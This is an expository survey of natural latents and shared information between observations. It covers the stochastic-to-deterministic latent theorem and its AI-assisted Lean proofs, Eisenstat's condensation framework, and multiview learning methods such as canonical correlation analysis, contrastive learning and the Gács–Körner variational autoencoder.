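The guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's requires deterministic natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024). Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, because one can look for three variables such that each mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell would therefore like every stochastic natural latent to come with a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

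With no errors, the claim is true and fairly easy to prove. A stochastic latent can then carry no information about the data beyond the common part, for the same reason that the two doctors with different tests could both work out the probability of measles from the common part alone. The common part is therefore also a mediator, and it is deterministic. It is harder to show that small errors stay small. Wentworth and Lorell offered 500 dollars for a proof in April 2025. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives their own proof, with which they closed the bounty that August.

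Their proof had two steps. The first was to resample the latent V by drawing a new value at random from the distribution of V given X2. Once X2 is known, X1 adds no information about the new latent, so one of the redundancy errors is exactly zero. The second step was to reduce the remaining errors as far as possible. They argued that any two values of the resulting latent that could occur with the same X2 must make identical predictions and can therefore be merged. After merging, X2 determines the latent. The errors were supposed to grow at most ninefold over the two steps.

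The first step was wrong. It relied on a lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) that resampling increases the other redundancy error by only a limited factor. To prove it, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the latent with one that is blank nearly all the time, which scales every error down in proportion. They then used an approximation to the errors that works when the two distributions being compared are almost the same. But making the latent mostly blank doesn't bring the distributions closer in the way the approximation requires. If a value has probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other before the change, it might have 0.0002 and 0.0001 afterwards, and one is still twice the other.

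*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* recounts how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof. According to the lemma, the error after resampling is at most nine times the larger of the two original redundancy errors, and they had been hoping to lower that factor. In their first counterexample the ratio was slightly more than ten, and they soon found others in which it grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but attributed them to rounding errors. They checked the new counterexamples within days and wrote that they were more than 80 per cent sure the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

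The theorems about Alice and Bob did not depend on the lemma, because they start from deterministic redundancy. But without the lemma, Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that concentrating on deterministic latents left nothing important out.

Harwood and Gillen then looked for evidence about the claim by comparing latents on the sum of their three errors. A constant and a copy of X1 are always available as deterministic latents. The constant's only error is its mediation error, which equals the mutual information between X1 and X2. The copy's only error is a redundancy error of H(X1 | X2). For the noisy bit pair, the total error is 0.714 for the constant and 0.286 for the copy, and no deterministic latent has a lower total than the copy. The hidden bit W, which is stochastic, has a total error of 0.228.

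In the cases that Harwood and Gillen examined numerically, the best deterministic latent never scored more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one. They found this ratio for pairs of fair bits, and long searches over observables with three values each found no higher ratio. They couldn't turn this into a proof. They had hoped to show that stochastic latents do badly whenever constants and copies do, but a commenter pointed out a counterexample. If two strings share their first k bits and are otherwise unrelated, constants and copies both have an error of k bits, yet the shared bits are an exact natural latent.

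Lorell announced a proof in *Redux* in August 2026, after spending about a month getting language models to write it in Lean. The theorem is that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times the total error of any stochastic latent, where C is the same for all distributions. The proof gave C = 1,771. A second person, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean without AI, confirmed that the proof also establishes their version.

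Others then lowered the constant with further Lean proofs, first to 698 and later to 96. Another result shows that it cannot be below 1.948, so Harwood and Gillen's 1.82 was not quite the worst case. Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5. He describes the original proof as unfit for human readers, and it gives no practical way to construct the deterministic latent. Another proof, written mainly by GPT-5.6, extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

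A stronger version that one commenter wanted is false. In that version, the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and at most a bounded multiple of its redundancy error. The AI model Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample, a latent for the noisy bit pair that reveals X with probability 0.01 and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 99 per cent of 0.714 bits, and its redundancy error is 1 per cent of 0.286 bits. A constant has slightly too much mediation error to qualify, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.286 bits, which is 100 times that of the stochastic latent. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller probability makes the ratio arbitrarily large. The counterexample depends on allowing no extra mediation error. If even a little is allowed, the constant qualifies once the probability is small enough.

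Because C is 96, the theorem is informative only for very good stochastic latents. If Alice has one with a total error of 0.001 bits, a deterministic latent exists with a total error below 0.1 bits, and the guarantee about Bob applies to that latent rather than to her original one. The bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error of at most about 96 bits, while a constant has an error of 3.9 bits.

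## What if the shared structure has many parts?

Suppose three photographs come from the same afternoon. The weather, sunny or cloudy, is the same in all three. The first two photographs show the same dog, which is brown or white, and the third shows no dog. Each photograph also shows a different person, who is standing or sitting. If these five facts are independent fair bits, the first two photographs contain 3 bits each and the third contains 2.

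The three photographs have no natural latent. A mediator has to include the dog's colour, because otherwise the first photograph would still help to predict the second. A redundant variable can't include it, because the third photograph doesn't reveal it. This conflict arises because the photographs have two shared latents, which affect different photographs. Noise isn't the cause, since every photograph shows its facts perfectly.

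Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) handles shared structure with many parts by allowing one latent for each subset of the observables. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) calls this subset the latent's scope. Three photographs have seven possible scopes, from each photograph alone to all three together, and an agent can leave any scope unused by making its latent a constant. The only rule is that the latents whose scopes include a photograph must together determine everything in it.

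### Scoring an arrangement of latents

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains Eisenstat's score with the analogy of an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The score is the total amount of text fetched. The questions correspond to observables, the notebooks to latents and the tags to scopes.

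Write L_A for the latent with scope A. The score for a set B of observables is

score(B) = the sum of H(L_A | all latents whose scopes strictly contain A),

taken over every scope A that overlaps B. The sum uses conditional entropies because the clerk always fetches the latents with larger scopes too, so a notebook doesn't have to repeat what they contain. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables in B, because the latents it counts determine those observables.

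The table compares three arrangements for the photographs. In the first, the weather and the dog's colour are separate latents. The scope of the weather latent is all three photographs, and the scope of the colour latent is the first two. In the second, a single latent whose scope is all three photographs holds both the weather and the dog's colour. In both, each person's pose is a latent whose scope is only that person's photograph. In the third, the photographs share no latents, and each has one latent that holds all its contents.

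| Photographs asked about | Entropy | Two shared latents | One shared latent | No shared latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **6** |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **5** |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **5** |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **8** |

The first arrangement matches the entropy in every row. The second wastes a bit when someone asks only about the third photograph, because the clerk fetches the dog's colour unnecessarily. The third wastes bits whenever a question covers several photographs, because the clerk reads the same facts more than once.

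The third arrangement works perfectly for questions about one photograph, so shared latents score better only because visitors can ask several questions at once. Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by its results, and has the same doubt about the rule that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook. The score also doesn't count the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks.

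### When is a perfect score possible?

Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if its score for every set of observables equals that set's entropy. This happens exactly when two conditions hold. First, each observable by itself determines every latent whose scope includes it. Second, given the latents whose scopes strictly contain A, the latent L_A is independent of every other latent except those whose scopes lie inside A.

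The first condition follows from the scores for single observables. The latents that affect a photograph determine it, so if they have no more entropy than the photograph, the photograph must also determine them.

With only two observables, a perfect condensation exists if and only if an exact natural latent does. The noisy bit pair has no exact natural latent, so it has no perfect condensation. If its hidden bit W is the shared latent, the score exceeds the entropy by about 0.17 bits for either observed bit alone and by 0.06 bits for both together. With no shared latent, the excess is zero for either observed bit alone and 0.71 bits for both together.

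Demski notes that some data do not allow even an approximately perfect condensation. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Any two of these bits are independent, so they cannot each determine the same non-constant latent. But any two together determine the third, so storing all three separately takes 3 bits when their entropy is only 2. Adding a shared latent reduces the waste for some questions but increases it for others.

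### What two perfect condensations have in common

Suppose Alice and Bob have perfect condensations of the same observables, with the same probabilities. Choose any scope A and group Alice's latent for A with all her latents whose scopes contain A. By Eisenstat's exact agreement theorem, this group and the corresponding group in Bob's model are functions of each other.

The theorem compares groups because single latents may not match. Suppose Alice's latent for the first two photographs is the dog's colour. Bob's is 1 if the dog is brown and the weather sunny, or if the dog is white and the weather cloudy, and 0 otherwise. Bob's scores are also perfect. His latent and Alice's are independent, but anyone who also knows the weather can work out each from the other.

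The proof uses the earlier argument that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Take the scope containing photographs 1 and 2. Each of these photographs determines Alice's group, so Bob's latents that affect photograph 1 determine it, and so do his latents that affect photograph 2. These two sets are independent given the latents they share, which make up Bob's group for photographs 1 and 2. Alice's group is therefore redundant across the two sets, and Bob's group is a mediator between them, so Bob's group determines Alice's. For a larger scope, the proof repeats this step, adding one observable at a time.

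Condensation also helps when Alice and Bob divide the data differently, as they did with the four bits consisting of two copies each of two fair bits. If they treat all four bits as separate observables, one perfect condensation has a latent for each pair of copies, and any other perfect condensation must agree with it. The agents still need the same list of observables, but they don't need to group them the same way beforehand. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) adds that the observables can be any variables that both agents already have in their models, not just raw data.

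### Natural latents as a special case

An exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation with a simple structure. The natural latent has all the observables as its scope, each observable is its own latent, and every other scope is empty. No other scope contains the full set, so the group for the full set contains only the natural latent. The agreement theorem then implies that two agents' natural latents are functions of each other, as Wentworth and Lorell proved directly. For an approximate natural latent, each score exceeds the entropy by at most the mediation error plus the redundancy error.

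A single condensation can contain several natural latents. The weather is a natural latent for photographs 1 and 3, and the weather together with the dog's colour is one for photographs 1 and 2. For any set of observables in a perfect condensation, the latents that affect at least two members of the set together form a mediator, which can still be recovered if any one observable is missing. For all three photographs, the mediator is the weather and the dog's colour, and any two photographs reveal both. This is weaker than full redundancy, because photograph 3 alone does not reveal the dog's colour.

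### How information leaks between neighbouring latents

Suppose a coin has one of 16 equally likely biases, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and somebody flips it 100 times. Alice has one shared latent, the bias, with all 100 flips as its scope. Bob splits the bias in two. His latent for all 100 flips records only which side the coin favours, and a second latent holds the remaining 3 bits but has only the first 99 flips as its scope. The split barely worsens Bob's scores, none of which rises by more than about 0.09 bits. Yet his latent for all 100 flips leaves 3 of the 4 bits in Alice's latent unknown, because those bits are now in a latent whose scope is one flip smaller.

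Eisenstat's approximate agreement theorem (Theorem 6.8 in the paper) allows for such leaks. It bounds how much uncertainty remains about Alice's latent once we know a chosen collection of Bob's latents. This collection can include neighbouring latents that may hold leaked information.

We can leave one of Bob's latents out of the collection if the observables outside its scope nearly determine Alice's latent, because the excluded latent has no effect on those observables. In the coin example, only the last flip is outside the scope of Bob's second latent, and a single flip reveals little about the bias. The theorem therefore gives no good bound unless the collection includes Bob's second latent.

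To exclude several latents, we repeat this step with several sets of observables. The total bound consists of the uncertainty about Alice's latent that each set leaves, plus a mediation error each time we combine two groups of Bob's latents. The mediation error measures how much one group still reveals about the other once their common members are known. The bound therefore gets worse as we exclude more latents.

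### Almost perfect condensation

We often can't get a low score for every question. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and both are equally likely. To answer a question about one flip, the clerk must fetch the bias, which is 1 bit, and what the flip adds to it, which is 0.47 bits. The score is 1.47 bits, but the flip's entropy is only 1 bit. For ten flips, the score exceeds the entropy by only about 0.003 bits, because ten flips nearly determine the bias.

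In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a definition that ignores this kind of waste on small questions. An almost perfect condensation satisfies three conditions:

- The number of non-constant latents is limited.
- Any set with more than k of the observables in a latent's scope nearly determines that latent.
- If two groups of latents each include every latent with a larger scope than one of their members, the groups are nearly independent given the latents they share.

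Low scores imply the second and third conditions. The converse requires a stronger version of the second condition, in which even small sets of observables nearly determine the latents that affect them.

How closely two agents' latents match then depends on how different the scopes are. Eisenstat calls an arrangement well separated if, for any two latents that each affect several observables, at least one latent's scope contains more than k observables that the other's lacks. Bob's split of the coin's bias fails this test because the two scopes differ by only one flip.

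If both agents' arrangements are well separated, their latents should match one to one. Each latent should nearly determine its partner once the latents with larger scopes are known. If only one agent's arrangement is well separated, each latent in it should match a small group of the other agent's latents. If neither arrangement is well separated, a few of one agent's latents still determine each of the other agent's latents.

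Eisenstat's example uses many dice with unknown biases. Each observable is the sum of one roll from each of two different dice, and each die contributes to many sums. The latents are the biases, which qualify if each die appears in enough sums and no two dice appear in nearly the same sums. Eisenstat concedes that the example is somewhat artificial and would like more natural ones.

Some of these results are better established than others. Eisenstat's 2025 paper proves the conditions for perfect condensation, the exact agreement theorem and Theorem 6.8. There are also public proofs for the constructions that turn natural latents into condensations and back, and for the link between low scores and the conditions for almost perfect condensation. But Eisenstat has only described the three matching results informally, without a full statement or proof. A public proof sketch covers a version that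 replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program, but only for two particular arrangements. The one-to-one match may also need a further assumption, such as that no latent is superfluous.

The version based on program length lets the agents compare particular data without first agreeing on probabilities. However, Demski points out that writing down one coin flip takes a full bit no matter how biased the coin is, so a latent for the bias saves nothing unless each observable contains several flips.

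### Random walks and pictures

The one-to-one result needs a gap between the scopes of different latents, and much real data may not have one. For example, in a walk of 1,000 steps, each equally likely to go up or down by 1, the position at any step is an exact mediator between the earlier and later parts. Alice could therefore use the position at step 500 as her top latent, then the positions near the middle of each half, and so on down to single steps. Bob could do the same but start with the position at step 480.

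Neither choice is better, and the latents don't match. The position at step 500 has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, and Bob's top latent leaves about 3.2 of those bits unknown. If Bob also has latents for steps 495 and 505, those two together leave less than 2 bits unknown. Eisenstat expects that, in general, a few of one agent's finer latents will nearly determine each of the other's coarser ones. Whether a stronger result is possible is an open question.

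A picture of a tree raises a similar difficulty. One latent might describe the tree's position and rough shape, and another might describe a branch. To match two agents' tree latents without using the branch latent, we must be able to infer the tree's shape from the parts of the picture outside the branch. This is easy if the branch is a twig and hard if it makes up a third of the tree. Trees have branches of every size in between, so no value of k separates the two kinds of latent cleanly.

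The number of pixels is also a poor measure of how much they reveal, because a hundred neighbouring pixels show less of a tree's outline than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a geometric condition, such as requiring every point in the latent's scope to lie close to an observed one. This makes the definition more flexible, but it's unclear whether ordinary pictures would satisfy it or how two agents would choose the same condition.

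### Scores for a language model's features

Eisenstat's theory describes what a good arrangement looks like but gives no method for finding one. The number of possible scopes also doubles with each added observable, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. Kirchner instead took features from inside small language models using a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature's scope was the set of word positions it was correlated with.

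On artificial data with seven planted latents, these features achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement over storing every observable separately. On the openings of children's stories, they scored better than features from two simpler methods. On random passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of separate storage. Kirchner doesn't conclude that web text has no shared latents, because word positions may be the wrong observables. "Once upon a time" usually occupies the same positions in a story's opening, whereas a topic or a phrase can occur anywhere in a random passage. The theorem predicts that two separately obtained sets of features with good scores will agree with each other, but Kirchner did not test this.

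## What can learning algorithms recover from paired observations?

The theorems so far mostly assume that the agents know the probability of every pair of observations, but real agents usually have only examples. Suppose they have many pairs of recordings, where both recordings in a pair were made during the same event, and nobody has labelled what the two have in common. Karakasis and Saad give the example of a microphone that records a speaker while sensors track the tongue, lips and jaw. Both recordings depend on the sound being spoken and on the speaker's age. Only the microphone picks up the acoustics of the room, and only the sensors pick up small involuntary movements.

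Most of the theory describes such data with the equations

X = F(S, A) and Y = G(S, B).

S is the shared factor, A and B are private factors, and F and G are unknown functions called mixing functions. Each factor may consist of several numbers. The agents see many pairs of X and Y, but never S, A or B. Each agent has to learn an encoder, a function f or g to apply to its own view.

Learning algorithms usually aim for an encoder f that satisfies f(X) = h(S) for some invertible function h, so that its output contains all the information in S and none of the private information. A guarantee of this is called block-identifiability. The agents can't expect to recover S itself, because renaming its values and adjusting F and G to match would produce the same data. If S consists of several numbers, h may also mix them, so that a speaker's age and pitch come out as two combinations of age and pitch.

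### Canonical correlation analysis

The oldest method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), dates from 1936, when Hotelling applied it to schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores. Each agent forms a weighted sum of its measurements, and CCA chooses both sets of weights to make the two sums as highly correlated as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations of these pairs are called canonical correlations. They are the singular values of the matrix

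Σ_X^(−1/2) · Σ_XY · Σ_Y^(−1/2),

where Σ_X and Σ_Y contain the covariances within each view and Σ_XY those between the views. This is the calculation that gave the maximal correlation of the noisy bit pair, but restricted to weighted sums.

For example, suppose each agent has two microphones. The voice s and the local noises a and b are independent, with average 0 and variance 1.

| | First microphone | Second microphone |
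|---|---|---|
| First agent | s + 10a | 2s + 10a |
| Second agent | s + 10b | s − 10b |

The noise is so loud that no microphone of the first agent has a correlation above 0.02 with any microphone of the second. But the first agent can subtract its first recording from its second and get s, and the second agent can average its two recordings and also get s. These sums have a correlation of 1. Any other sums have the form ps + qa and rs + tb, with correlation

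pr / √((p² + q²)(r² + t²)),

which reaches 1 or −1 only if q and t are both zero. CCA therefore finds the voice, however loud the noise. A method that looked for the strongest signal in the first agent's view alone would return a sum that is about 98 per cent noise.

Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos proved the general theorem, which Karakasis and Saad explain. Suppose the mixing is linear and there is no further noise. Let the shared factor have D dimensions and the private factors have L₁ and L₂ dimensions. CCA then recovers the shared factor, up to an invertible linear map, under two conditions.

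The first condition is that each view mixes its factors without losing any. The first agent therefore needs at least D + L₁ measurements, and they must combine the factors in different proportions. If its second microphone recorded 2s + 20a, the recording would only be a louder copy of the first, and no weights could separate the voice from the noise.

The second condition is that the recorded values of the shared and private factors are linearly independent, which requires at least D + L₁ + L₂ samples. If the same noise reached both agents, CCA would return it as shared. The sample size matters even when the noises are unrelated. With three samples, the agents in the example can usually recover s. With only two, each agent can choose its two weights to produce any pair of outputs, so the agents can match perfectly on sums unrelated to the voice.

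Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos used CCA to recover signals from mobile phones near the boundary between two cells. Both base stations receive weak signals from these phones, along with much stronger signals from phones closer to each station. CCA recovers the weak signals because they are the only ones that both stations receive.

If a canonical correlation is 1, the views have a common part, but they can also have one when every canonical correlation is lower. Suppose the first agent sees a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size, and the second sees only its size. Both agents know the size, yet the correlation between their observations is 0, because a weighted sum can't turn the number into its size.

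Real microphones also add noise. If each of the four recordings contains extra independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the highest canonical correlation falls from 1 to about 0.89. If all the variables are also Gaussian, the agents no longer have a common part and are in the same position as the two thermometers.

### Nonlinear mixing

Tongue positions and sound waves are not weighted sums of the same few quantities, so the agents usually need nonlinear encoders. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that, with a single view and no further assumptions, independent samples of an arbitrary nonlinear mixture don't determine the factors behind it. With a second view, the first agent's output must also match something the second agent can compute.

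*Nonlinear Multiview Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2019) allows only a limited kind of nonlinearity. The factors are mixed linearly, then an unknown invertible function distorts each measurement separately, as when an amplifier compresses loud sounds. In the microphone example, the first agent can cancel its local noise only after undoing the distortion in both recordings. Otherwise some of the noise remains, and the second agent can't match it. The paper shows that, under suitable conditions, requiring the outputs to match removes the distortions and leaves a linear CCA problem.

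A later paper by Lyu and co-authors allows any smooth, invertible mixing functions but assumes that S, A and B are independent of one another. *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2023) reports Lyu et al.'s result that the agents can recover the shared and private factors as separate blocks if they know how many dimensions each has. Otherwise, they may mistake part of the shared factor for a private one.

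Karakasis and Sidiropoulos aim to recover only the shared factor, S, so they can assume less. The private factors may depend on S, as when a louder voice produces more echo, as long as they are independent of each other once S is known. Each view must determine S but doesn't have to determine its private factor. Their method requires the encoders' outputs to match exactly and to predict the views as well as possible. They prove that the outputs then depend only on S. The outputs also retain all of S if different values of S always lead to different average observations.

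### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains encoders to give similar outputs for two views of the same event and different outputs for views of different events. In 2021, von Kügelgen and co-authors analysed a common version in which the second view is an altered copy of the first, such as a photograph with changed colours. They divided the latent factors into content, which is the same in both views, and style, which may change. They proved that contrastive learning recovers the content as a block, even if content influences style and the two are therefore not independent.

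Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extend this to views of different kinds, such as pictures and captions. Each kind of data has its own mixing function and may have private factors that the other lacks entirely. With very many mismatched examples, the training objective approaches

average distance between f(X) and g(Y) − ½ · (H(f(X)) + H(g(Y))),

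which the encoders minimize. H is here a version of entropy for continuous variables. The first term rewards matching, and the second rewards outputs that are spread out. These are also the two requirements in the definition of the common part.

The proof uses each term in turn. If the outputs always match, f can depend only on content, because anything else might differ between the views. If the outputs are confined to a cube with as many dimensions as the content, their entropy is highest when they fill the cube evenly. A smooth function can do this only if it uses every dimension of the content, and von Kügelgen and co-authors show that it must then be invertible.

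Under this definition, anything with a positive probability of changing counts as style rather than content, however rarely it changes. Similarly, any positive probability in the joining cell of the two-block table eliminates the common part, however small that probability is.

### More than two views

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows any number of views, each depending on only some of the latents. For example, an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may reveal an infection. The paper's main example has six latents and four views.

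| View | Latents it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Contrastive learning on any set of two or more views recovers, as a block, the latents that affect every view in the set. In an example with four views, views 1 and 2 give latents 1, 2, 3 and 5, while all four views give only latents 1 and 2. Comparing views cannot separate latent 1 from latent 2, because every view depends on both.

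These blocks are the groups of latents on which two perfect condensations must agree. Eisenstat's theory has no training objective for finding them, but Yao and colleagues provide one. Training new encoders for every set of views would take a lot of computation, since even four views form 11 sets of two or more. Yao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem in which each view has one encoder, and learned switches select the outputs that belong to each block. The agents don't need to know the size of any block beforehand, but they need to know how many latents affect each view.

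Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, also study factors shared by some of the views, but without using contrastive learning. They require only that different latents produce different observations, so a view may have far more measurements than latents. Earlier work requires mixing functions with smooth inverses. Relaxing that requirement is a smaller advance than they claim, because Daunhawer and colleagues already allow the observations to lie on a thin surface in a much larger space, as photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels.

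More importantly, Benhamza and colleagues can sometimes recover each latent separately instead of as part of a block. This requires that the causal links between latents are sparse and that for every view there is another view with which it shares nothing, directly or through a third view. Two agents who share a latent and have no other views can't meet the second condition, so for them the guarantee still covers only the whole block.

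### Why each view has to determine the shared factor

If F is invertible, X determines both S and A, and if G is invertible, Y determines both S and B. Each agent could then compute S exactly from its own view if it knew its mixing function. S is therefore a redundant variable, and the views have a common part. Assuming invertible mixing removes the difficulty that Gács and Körner identified, so the agents only have to learn which functions recover S from their views.

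*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) proves that if S, A and B are independent and the mixing is invertible, S is the entire common part. S is then also a mediator, and so an exact natural latent. But in Daunhawer and colleagues' model, content is generally not a mediator, because the views' styles may also be related.

These theorems don't cover two agents with one noisy microphone each. The first agent's recording is the sum of a voice and some noise, and a single number can't determine both. The noisy bit pair has the same problem, because an agent can't tell from a bit whether an error has flipped it.

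A photograph can also fail to determine its latents exactly, even though it has many more pixels than the scene has objects. If every pixel has its own independent noise, the private factor alone has as many dimensions as the photograph. Adding even one shared dimension makes the total too large for a smooth, invertible mixing function. Many pixels may still determine the shared factor very precisely, as a thousand flips nearly determine the bias of Carol's coin, but these theorems don't bound the remaining error.

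### A stronger result for Gaussian latents

*Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) covers a case in which the two agents' views have no latent variable in common. Latents S determine the first agent's view, and latents S′, which are correlated with S but not equal to it, determine the second agent's. Nonlinear CCA looks for the encoders whose outputs have the highest total canonical correlation. Han and colleagues prove that the best encoders recover S and S′ up to an affine map, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, without the arbitrary distortions that the other theorems allow.

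The proof assumes that S and S′ are jointly Gaussian and that the encoders have as many outputs as there are latents. It also assumes that each encoder's outputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with variance 1) and that the smallest canonical correlation between S and S′ exceeds the square of the largest.

The last condition is needed because a nonlinear function of a strongly shared latent can have a higher correlation than a weakly shared latent. Suppose two pairs of latents have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. The squares of the first pair have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, so an encoder with two outputs scores higher by outputting the first latent and its square than by outputting both latents. If the second correlation is 0.85 instead, it exceeds 0.81, and the encoder recovers both latents. In general, any function of the latents can be expanded in a series of polynomials, and every term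 beyond the linear ones has a correlation no greater than the square of the largest correlation between paired latents.

Han and colleagues prove similar results for several other distributions, including the Gamma and Poisson. Even when both agents recover their latents, their outputs can match only as closely as S and S′ do. Under the theorem, each encoder can also rotate its latents differently, so the agents may need a further linear step to align their outputs.

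### Agreement that the encoders manufacture

All the nonlinear theorems above are about encoders that are optimal for the true distribution. With finitely many examples, flexible encoders can produce perfectly matching outputs even if the views have nothing in common. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos show this for deep CCA, which uses neural networks as encoders.

Suppose there are 1,000 training pairs, and each encoder has one output, which must have average 0 and variance 1. Both encoders could output 22.4 for the first pair, −22.4 for the second and 0 for the other 998. These outputs satisfy both requirements and have a correlation of 1. But the encoders have only learned to recognize two examples, which they could do even if the pairs were shuffled so that the views were unrelated, so their agreement on new examples would be uninformative.

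An earlier method, kernel CCA, builds its functions from measures of similarity to the training examples. With one popular measure, the Gaussian kernel, each agent can produce any set of outputs that averages 0 on the training examples, so every canonical correlation is 1 whatever the data are. The two-sample microphone example fails for the same reason. More samples help in that example but not in kernel CCA, because each new one also gives each agent another weight to choose.

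The standard remedy is to penalize complicated functions. Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton proved that, under some conditions on the distribution, kernel CCA converges to the right functions as the number of samples grows, provided the penalty shrinks slowly enough. For a particular data set, the correlation still depends on the size of the penalty. Karakasis and Saad therefore say that it is informative only when compared with the correlation the same settings give for unrelated views.

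Another remedy is to require that a decoder network can rebuild each view from its encoder's output. This excludes the solution with 998 zeros, because the decoder could not rebuild different examples from identical outputs. But the encoders could still give every pair its own arbitrary code. The requirement also rewards the encoders for keeping private information, which the decoder needs to rebuild each view.

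Karakasis and Sidiropoulos measured this leakage on artificial data. The shared factor was one of four categories, and the private factors were about 63 times as powerful. After training on 3,000 pairs, they sorted the outputs into four clusters and measured how accurately these matched the categories. Accuracy fell from 96 per cent when training gave little weight to rebuilding the views to 48 per cent when it gave rebuilding a high weight. Their own method rebuilds each view from the other view's output, so private information doesn't help. Its accuracy was 98 per cent at the low weight and 90 per cent at the high one.

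In the same experiment, deep CCA without rebuilding scored 97 per cent, and linear CCA scored 92 per cent. So the encoders didn't find the meaningless solutions, although the training objective didn't exclude them. The experiment favoured the encoders, because they had the same architecture as the networks that generated the data.

### The Gács–Körner variational autoencoder

Kleinman and colleagues try to learn the common part directly from images. They use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns each observation into a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the observation from a code drawn from that distribution. Their version has one code shared by the paired observations and a private code for each observation.

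Kleinman and colleagues require only that both encoders give the same distribution over the shared code, rather than the same value, for any two views that can occur together. Among all such codes, they look for the one that carries the most information about either view.

For variables with finitely many values, this weaker constraint does not let the agents share more information. As with the two doctors' probabilities of measles, the distribution is constant across each connected component, so the code is at best a copy of the common part, possibly with added noise. For the noisy bit pair, the code still carries no information. The weaker constraint is useful because a neural network can learn to satisfy it gradually.

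In practice, the network minimizes the sum of four terms:

- the error in rebuilding both views;
- a penalty for any difference between the two distributions over the shared code;
- a low price for information in the shared code;
- a high price for information in the private codes.

If the private codes were not penalized more than the shared code, the network could put everything in the private codes. During training, the decoder also receives the shared code from one of the two encoders, chosen at random, so each encoder must be able to produce it alone.

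The main test used computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The two pictures in each pair had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, but independently chosen colours. The table gives the information, in bits, that Kleinman and colleagues could extract from each code.

| Factor | Available | Shared code | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
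| Object colour | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |
| Size | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

The shared code contained about 8.5 of the 8.9 bits that the pictures had in common and none of the information about colour. The estimates are lower bounds, so some are slightly negative. In another test, the pairs were handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated at random. The shared code captured the digit, and the private code captured the rotation. A contrastive encoder also captured the digit but discarded the rotation.

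The separation in the first test is impressive, but the network is less accurate at measuring how much the views share. It estimated that the shared code held 15 bits of information, well above the true 8.9. Kleinman and colleagues needed the real factors to get the accurate figures in the table, and those factors are unknown for ordinary data. They also prove that an ideal version of the method recovers the common part, but only if the penalty weight on private information is below 1, and their experiments used 10.

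A program drew these pictures without noise from independent factors, so they had a common part by construction. Kleinman and colleagues also compared frames of animated video and found that the shared information generally fell as the gap between frames grew. It rose again at the longest gap, perhaps because many characters had returned to their starting positions.

### Training together is a form of planning

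The encoders don't need to exchange messages after training, but the training objective compares their outputs on every pair. This amounts to the mild form of not communicating, in which the agents agree on their functions beforehand. In the microphone example, the first agent has to subtract one of its recordings from the other to recover the voice. If the voice and noise are Gaussian, the agent can't tell from its own recordings that this difference is the voice. It can learn this only from the second agent's recordings of the same events.

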